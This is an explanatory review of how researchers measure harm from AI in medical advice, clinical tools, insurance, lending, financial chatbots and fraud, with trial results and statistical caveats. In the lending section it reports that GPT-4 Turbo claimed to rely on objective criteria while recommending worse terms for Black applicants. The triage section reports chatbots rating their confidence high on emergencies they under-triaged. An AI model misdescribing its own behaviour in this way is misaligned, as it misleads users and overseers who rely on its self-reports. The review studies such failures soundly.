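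As the last two rows show, a trial needs fewer people if it measures a substitute outcome, a more common event that stands in for the rare one. For example, researchers could measure low mood, which might affect 15% of people, instead of suicidal planning. Detecting a relative rise of a tenth would then take 9,300 people per group. But the researchers would learn only about low mood. A chatbot that cheered up thousands of mildly unhappy users would look successful in the trial even if it gave terrible answers to the few in crisis.

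A substitute measure is only as good as the evidence linking it to the harm. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that researchers often choose outcomes because a platform already records them, and asks them to explain how these outcomes relate to people's welfare. For instance, time spent chatting is easy to record, but it could indicate either dependence or a useful product. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, cites the surrogate index, a method that combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term effect. The method needs earlier data connecting those measures to the long-term outcome, and it assumes that the product affects that outcome only through them. It is hard to get that data or justify that assumption for a new kind of chatbot.

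Researchers can also study rare harms by starting with people who have already been harmed and comparing their earlier AI use with that of similar people who have not. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study. It needs far fewer participants, but it depends on a fair comparison group and accurate records of which AI systems each person used.

### What a null result shows

A null result, in which researchers find no statistically significant difference, is not proof of safety, though it is easily mistaken for it. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the idea of no effect but never for it. The confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

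In Zhao and colleagues' trial, for example, the people who had given up AI for longer were less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment ended (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). The estimated difference in general well-being was 0.065, which was not significant, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.19. A large effect on well-being is therefore unlikely, but a benefit as big as the one for loneliness is still quite possible.

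*Missing data as data* explains that if an event does not occur among n people in a study, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A study of 1,000 users with no serious injuries is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or three million injuries among a billion users. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 users without a case.

A study can still provide good evidence of safety if the researchers decide beforehand how large a harm must be to matter. Suppose the pharmacy chooses one extra overdose per 1,000 customers as its limit. If the interval runs from 0.2 fewer overdoses to 0.4 more, the whole interval is below the limit, and the pharmacy can reasonably say that the assistant does no meaningful harm on average. But the assistant might harm a minority, such as people with liver disease. According to *Principles and Guidelines for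 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself.

### How much proof a decision needs

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A few detailed case reports with a plausible explanation can be enough to justify a warning, because a warning is easy to issue and withdraw. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how reports from the public could serve as a warning system for digital harms. But false alarms can also do harm if they scare people away from the only help they have.

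Changing a product needs somewhat more evidence, but the company can gather it by testing the change. The pharmacy could have its assistant ask half its customers what else they are taking, and see whether fewer people in that half exceed the safe dose. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias want such tests to begin while researchers are still investigating the harm, according to the University of Cambridge's account of their 2025 paper in *Science*. They propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for starting a test, and would lower it further if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety testing. This seems fair, because otherwise a company could protect itself by preventing others from learning about the harm. Meeting the standard would justify trying a remedy, which is a much smaller step than making it compulsory.

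A binding rule affects many products and is hard to reverse, so a regulator should want to know how large the harm is, who suffers it and whether the rule would reduce it. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a sound claim should specify the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. "Chatbots cause loneliness" leaves out almost all of these. But regulators do not always have to wait for proof of injury. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to reduce foreseeable risks.

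In a lawsuit, the question is usually whether the product harmed one particular person, and American civil courts generally ask whether this is more likely than not. Suppose again that 3 in 1,000 customers overdose after asking the assistant, compared with 2 in 1,000 who read the leaflet. The assistant accounts for one in three of its users' overdoses, so on the statistics alone, any one customer who overdosed after asking it would probably have overdosed anyway. The assistant would have to more than double the overdose rate before the statistics supported that customer's claim. A regulator could therefore have good reason to act against a product even if the company selling it would win every lawsuit based on statistics alone.

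Evidence about the individual can change that. Mengesha and colleagues note that in the suicides that led to lawsuits over chatbots, people had often confided in the chatbot over thousands of messages. Such a transcript may persuade a jury that the chatbot caused the death even if no experiment has found an average effect, but a regulator could learn very little from it about how many other users are in danger.

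## Finding harm in medical care and health advice

Medicine accounted for only 1.5% of the university papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, but doctors also publish a lot about AI in their own journals. Most of that research does not involve patients. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Trials of older kinds of medical AI are more common. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86, many of them on software that spots growths in the bowel or reads scans.

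Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) knew of only two earlier studies of language models supporting staff in a working clinic when they wrote *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Use has grown much faster than the evidence. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* reports that the American Medical Association put the share of physicians using AI at 38% in 2023 and 81% in 2026, though AI here includes tools for paperwork and scheduling.

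Members of the public ask chatbots about symptoms, clinicians use AI for diagnosis and records, and insurers and hospitals use it to decide who gets care. To find harm from chatbots, researchers need to know what people did after the conversation. To find harm from clinicians' tools, they need to follow the patients, because a decision that looks better may not improve anyone's health. Insurers and hospitals keep records of whom they turned down, but outsiders rarely see those records.

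### People asking chatbots about symptoms

The best experiment on medical advice from chatbots is a British study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,298 adults imagined that they were ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

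Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

| Group | Model alone: named a relevant condition | Model alone: chose the right care | Model named a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Relevant conditions named per participant response (95% interval) |
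|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Participants who used a chatbot named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in at most 44% of cases, about the same as the control group.

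The models' answers included a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the full text of a scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with people, probably because people left things out. The researchers read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later.

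The larger drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, came when participants had to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

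The usual tests would not have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where the people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

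For someone who is ill, choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. The comparison was demanding because people in Britain can already use a good public website. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that people leave out. People in real pain may also describe it differently from volunteers who were paid £2.25 to take part.

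Some of the same problems appear in real conversations. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) searched 41,500 health conversations from 1,558 paid American volunteers for people who repeated a request or asked what an answer meant. People repeated requests less often when short answers used a more varied vocabulary, but the difference shrank as answers got longer. This method can find answers that people struggle with, but it misses people who confidently misunderstand an answer, and they may be in more danger.

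### Tests on emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms.

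Those 64 responses come from only four cases and two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health made 28 of its 33 errors on asthma, an error rate of 88%, compared with 16% for ketoacidosis. It made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Running a case 16 times shows how stable the answer is, but does not make the case more typical of emergencies. The results are good evidence of a dangerous weakness with asthma, but the 52% is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

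In the test, ChatGPT Health also had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, 21% when the message sounded like a patient's but still required a one-letter answer, and 50% when they could answer freely.

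All the free answers that counted as errors advised seeing a doctor the same day, which counts as too slow on the four-point scale. Many of the free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a certain symptom or reading appeared. In a separate set of asthma messages, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The researchers could not check the original result on ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. But a rate that changes this much with the format is a poor estimate of what happens to users.

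Other tests have found large differences between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined 50 responses from each chatbot to high-risk breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Users cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to warn them of such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

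Studies with real patients have barely begun. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with people who had upcoming urgent-care appointments, while a doctor supervised in real time. There were about 100 patients, judging by the two who did not go on to their appointments and made up 2% of the total. None of the conversations triggered a safety alert, but with so few patients the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Unlike these patients, most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain have no doctor supervising the conversation.

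Researchers could use a case-control study to look for harm among people who use chatbots unsupervised. An emergency department could ask everyone who arrives with ketoacidosis whether they had consulted a chatbot, then compare those who came late with those who came in time. Hesitant people may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to arrive late, so the researchers would also need the saved conversations, with the patients' consent, to see whether the chatbot had told patients to wait.

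### Clinicians with an AI assistant

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most of the patients. In early 2025, it gave a random half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks the notes as the clinician fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they make all the decisions.

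*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult, an AI tool that supports clinicians' decisions. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool averted a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies that, by the panel's standards, clinicians without it made treatment errors in more than half of their visits.

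Patients' health did not clearly differ between the two groups. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the call. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In six of the 12 cases, the tool's alerts might have prevented harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

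OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and employed several authors. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much that could have affected the result. A more serious weakness is that the panel judged written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of the errors AI Consult prevented may therefore have been gaps in the record rather than in the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

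Patients' reports can also be unreliable. People who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than people who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

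Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians reversed the estimate, to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment mattered because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it.

The trial makes a large average harm unlikely. The researchers think any benefit is probably modest, although 13 fewer failures per 1,000 would be more than half of the control group's 20 per 1,000. The trial was too small to show much about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The written notes improved again. The odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high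 with the tool.

Abaluck and colleagues investigated why notes might improve more than care. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently. For 491 patients, the doctor later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

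The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's comments led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for anaemia and urinary infections, and the workers did not find significantly more disease. The tool and the staff's training differed from Penda's, but these results are a good reason not to assume that fewer errors in the notes mean healthier patients.

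It also casts doubt on the usual safeguard, a clinician who can reject bad advice. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

Penda's clinicians had similar trouble with an earlier version of AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from 2024. The doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in 118 visits, and follow-up found no patient harmed by its advice.

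Penda's own audit of 100 cases from that version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two teams must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of output. A developer's report that an audit found no harmful advice therefore means little unless the developer explains what counted as harmful.

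### Whether clinicians lose skills

A tool can improve clinicians' decisions while they use it but leave them worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

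A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study's design cannot show that lost skill caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the original rate. Since AI is supposed to raise detection, this suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The study covered 19 experienced doctors over a few months, and nobody knows whether the effect would last or trainees would fare worse.

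Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their tool, AI Consult. In the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the group whose alerts were hidden. The effect may differ from that of colonoscopy software because AI Consult comments after the clinician has entered a decision, whereas colonoscopy software points to growths while the doctor is still looking. But the drop in red alerts may also mean that clinicians learned what to write in the notes to avoid them.

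To test for loss of skill directly, hospitals could switch the software off on randomly chosen days and compare the results over a year or two with those of similar hospitals that have not yet introduced it.

### Deciding who gets care

Hospitals and insurers were using software to allocate care long before chatbots. The best-known harm from this software came to light because researchers obtained the records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that gave risk scores to patients at an American hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

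The developer had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

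A test of the program's accuracy would have missed this, since the program predicted costs well for both groups. The researchers needed scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for almost 50,000 patients to find the fault. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

Patients who suspect that an insurer's algorithm has harmed them cannot run such a study, and some have gone to court. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to override doctors, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to make coverage decisions.

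The 90% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it is not an error rate for the algorithm. According to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. Successful appeals are also common across the industry. KFF found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public scheme for older people, overturned about 82% of the denials that patients appealed in 2023.

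Company records provide better evidence. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. But other policies may also have changed in those years, and the rate does not show how many of the people denied care needed it.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Judges also let parts of similar lawsuits against Cigna and Humana proceed that year. None of these rulings decided whether an algorithm had wrongly denied anyone care.

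A regulator could find out faster by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials and approvals without seeing the algorithm's estimate. The sample would include people who never appealed, and the regulator could use the approvals to check whether the insurer's reviewers make as many mistakes when they agree with the patient's doctor.

### What device regulators see

Regulators' records are one place to look for harm from medical AI. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices, many of them more than once. About 43% of the recalls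 came within a year of authorisation.

These systems are better at catching broken products than wrong judgements. If a program misses a tumour, the scan looks normal, and a doctor who finds the cancer a year later may not know that software read the scan. The program has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because no such program finds every tumour. Individual reports also leave out how many scans the program has read, which is needed to work out its error rate. Nobody would have reported the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found, since no single patient's score looked wrong.

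The rules also don't cover many products. American law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can check the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA relaxed its guidance on such software in January 2026. Developers of consumer chatbots often state that their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people still use the chatbots to decide how urgently they need care, and suggest evaluating their safety before release, as for medical devices.

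In the EU, makers of medical devices already have to monitor their products and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems may not apply to these makers until August 2028.

Hospitals can measure missed diagnoses without waiting for new rules. A radiologist could reread a random sample of the scans that the software passed as normal. If the software missed something in one in 1,000 of those scans, rereading 3,000 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, assuming the radiologist did not overlook it too.

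## Finding harm in credit, financial advice and fraud

A lender cannot easily check whether the people its model turned down would have repaid, because they never got the loan. The model can therefore look accurate even if it rejects thousands of reliable borrowers. Hospitals can check for similar mistakes more easily, by rereading scans that their software passed as normal. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay, but it would have to accept the extra losses.

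### Testing a lending model

Most tests look instead for differences between groups that the applicants' finances do not justify. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 65% of Black applicants. The 15-point gap may reflect differences in income, debt or past repayment, so an analyst compares applicants who are alike in those respects. If a gap of 3 points remains, the lender has to explain it. The analyst can also compare default rates among borrowers who pay the same interest rate. If Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers, the lender has probably charged Black borrowers too much for the risk.

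Adjusting for finances can also hide unfairness, because a factor that helps to predict repayment can still penalise one group more than necessary. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's underwriting model had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. No court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement does not include the number of people who would have got a loan, or a cheaper one, from a fairer model. To find out, an analyst would have to rerun the old applications without the college default rate and see whose results changed.

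American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so even willing lenders find it hard to run these tests. Mortgages are the main exception, because the law requires lenders to collect this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. For other loans, analysts usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates make gaps look smaller. If one in five people in each estimated group belongs to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6.

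### Real mortgage decisions

The best evidence on real lending therefore comes from mortgages. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records that include the credit scores missing from the public data. Minority applicants tended to have lower scores and to borrow more relative to their means, and automated underwriting systems that do not consider race were less likely to approve them. Differences like these explained most of the gap in denial rates. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and at least part of it came from risk factors that lenders could see but the researchers could not.

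*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses different data, is less reassuring about access to loans. It reports gaps in access between minority and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same loan officer, but almost no gap in cost. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders that automate may differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that the software made lending fairer, but it is a reason not to assume that replacing loan officers with software makes lending less fair.

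Neither study settles whether the lending criteria are fair. If past discrimination left a family with little wealth, a program that ignores race but counts wealth will pass that disadvantage on. Bhutta and colleagues examined whether lenders treat similar applicants differently. The Massachusetts attorney general asked whether one of the criteria used to judge similarity was justified.

### Language models as underwriters

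An audit study avoids hidden differences between applicants because the researcher writes the applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

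| GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Credit score of about 654 | 13.3 percentage points | 0.47 percentage points |
| Average, when told to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 percentage points |

On a typical loan of $334,000 over 30 years, the extra 0.47 percentage points of interest would cost a borrower about $35,700. Labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The paper's introduction gives 52 points, probably because that figure covers several models. When asked beforehand whether it would discriminate, GPT-4 Turbo answered that it relied on objective criteria, so a model's description of its own behaviour can't replace testing.

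Bowen and colleagues found similar patterns across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The gaps also appeared when they replaced the race label with names or cities that suggested the applicant's race. The second result matters more for actual products, because a bank's chatbot will usually know a customer's name but not her race.

They then compared the model with real lenders, using approved loans for which they had credit scores and repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. After adjusting for risk, they found no racial gap in the lenders' interest rates, or in the model's when it was not given the borrower's race. When it was given the borrower's race, the model recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers. Lenders that followed those recommendations would have treated Black borrowers worse than the real lenders did,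 without predicting any better who would repay.

No borrower lost anything in this experiment, and the researchers do not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot to approve mortgages. Estimating harm from the result would require knowing how many real decisions a language model influences. If a lender followed such a model for 10,000 Black applicants, an 8.5-percentage-point gap would mean 850 extra refusals, but there would be none if a loan officer overruled every biased recommendation.

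The results also depend on the model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) ran a similar test on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, using matched mortgage applications with racially associated names. They found no bias in the models' recommendations, but associations with race persisted inside the models and grew stronger from layer to layer. A lender that adapts such a model to its own data could conceivably bring the bias back, so it should repeat the audit after every change instead of relying on the original model's result.

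### Asking a chatbot about money

Far more people ask chatbots about money than have a language model judge their mortgage application. Wang and colleagues studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories donated by 2,626 American volunteers, of whom 1,745 (66%) had at least one conversation about finance between July and October 2025. Finance made up about 11% of all the conversations, though this broad category includes tax, insurance and business finance.

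People repeated or reworded their requests more often when they wanted research, a comparison or an analysis of their own situation than when they were looking up a fact. The conversations closest to a decision therefore seem to be among the hardest to follow. The records end with the conversation, so they don't show how many people went on to buy a fund or change their pension, or whether they lost money as a result.

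The answers are easier to test. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 consumer questions about money, law, health and travel. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, although the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot answered without correcting the mistake, and someone who followed their advice could have paid in too much and broken the tax rules. But the bank might also have refused the payment, in which case the saver would have lost nothing.

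To measure losses, researchers could adapt the British experiment in which people used chatbots to assess imaginary symptoms. They could randomly assign participants to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use, ask them to choose the cheapest of several mortgages for a given household, and pay them more for better choices. The harm or benefit would be the difference in cost between the two groups' choices. This would work well for mortgages, debts and taxes, where one option is usually better than another.

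Investment advice needs a different measure, because a bad recommendation can make money by luck. Someone who puts all her savings into one company on a chatbot's advice may double them in a year. Researchers would do better to judge the advice by the fees she pays, how concentrated her risk is and whether she could still pay an unexpected bill than by her returns over a few months.

### How much fraud involves AI

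Fraud produces clearer losses, but it is much harder to tell whether AI was involved. Many victims do not know they are being defrauded. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the FBI's annual report on internet crime, agents contacted 3,780 people in 2025 who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of the fraud. Victims who do realise may still not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages. The fraudsters know but have no reason to say, and people who hang up on a fake call rarely report it.

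The FBI counted losses involving AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses. The table compares the AI figures reported by PPC Land with the FBI's totals for each type of fraud. In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money.

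| Type of fraud | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
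| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 4% |
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The FBI applies the AI label only if the person complaining mentions AI, so the last column partly measures what victims notice. A victim may later recognise a fake video of a celebrity, but an email written by a chatbot looks like any other email. The 1% for business email compromise is therefore probably much too low. The label can also overstate the use of AI, because a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" scheme would mention AI even if the fraudsters had used none.

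Losses from investment fraud alone that involved AI could be anywhere from $632 million to $7.2 billion. The lower figure comes from complaints that mention AI. The higher one is the amount lost to cryptocurrency investment schemes, a type of fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated images, video and voices, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses, because fraudsters ran such schemes before they had chatbots and would have taken some of the money anyway.

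Reported losses understate fraud because few victims file complaints. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), puts reported fraud losses at $15.9 billion in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. It estimates that fraud, including unreported losses, may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported amount.

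Such corrections are rough. The 4.8% comes from surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017, and someone who has lost her retirement savings is surely more likely to complain than someone who has lost $40. The Consumer Federation of America used a smaller correction and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes the estimate. The group also put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's $893 million. Its total is also about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to correct for victims who did not complain but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

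### Cloned voices and deepfake investment schemes

Scams that target families, such as a call in the cloned voice of a grandchild who needs bail money, make up a larger share of reported incidents than better-publicised frauds against companies, according to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026). Losses in complaints to the FBI about these "distress scams" totalled only about $5 million for 2025, whereas the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in a single case in 2024, when an employee transferred the money after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Whether researchers focus on companies or families will therefore depend on whether they rank frauds by money lost or by number of victims.

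Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether these scams are becoming more harmful relative to exposure. In an earlier version of their paper, they asked how many American adults lose money each year to a cloned voice impersonating someone they trust. They counted everyone with a phone as exposed, about 257 million people, a number that hardly changes from year to year. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 11 in 2022–2023 to 101 in 2024–2025, so they classified the harm as "escalating", although reported losses to impostor scams of all kinds grew by only 9% between 2023 and 2024.

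The result depends largely on counting exposure this way. If fraudsters made ten times as many calls and fooled the same proportion of people, exposure would stay the same and the harm rate would rise tenfold, even though no call had become more convincing. The measure is reasonable for a bank deciding whether to warn its customers, but it cannot show whether voice cloning makes fraud more effective.

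The current version leaves out the voice-clone case and measures exposure to deepfake investment scams by the number of attempts. Complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Attempts probably rose too, perhaps faster, but the available figures come from security companies and cover other kinds of attack, such as fake faces used to get past identity checks. Mengesha and colleagues therefore call the trend "unclassifiable". They had called the same scams "escalating" in the earlier version, which counted all internet users as exposed.

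Researchers could count scam attempts by setting up phone numbers and social media accounts that belong to nobody and recording who contacts them. This would catch the failed attempts that never reach the police, though not scams aimed at a particular family. Banks could ask every customer who reports a fraud the same questions about how the contact began and whether there was a voice or video call. They could then check a sample of saved recordings for cloned voices instead of relying on the victim's guess.

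### When trading programs act alike

Trading programs can harm investors who never use AI. One way is herding. Suppose ten funds each use a program that has a 10% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If the programs decide independently, the chance that all ten sell together is one in ten billion. If all ten funds rely on the same model and data, that chance could be as high as one in ten, and selling on that scale could cause a crash.

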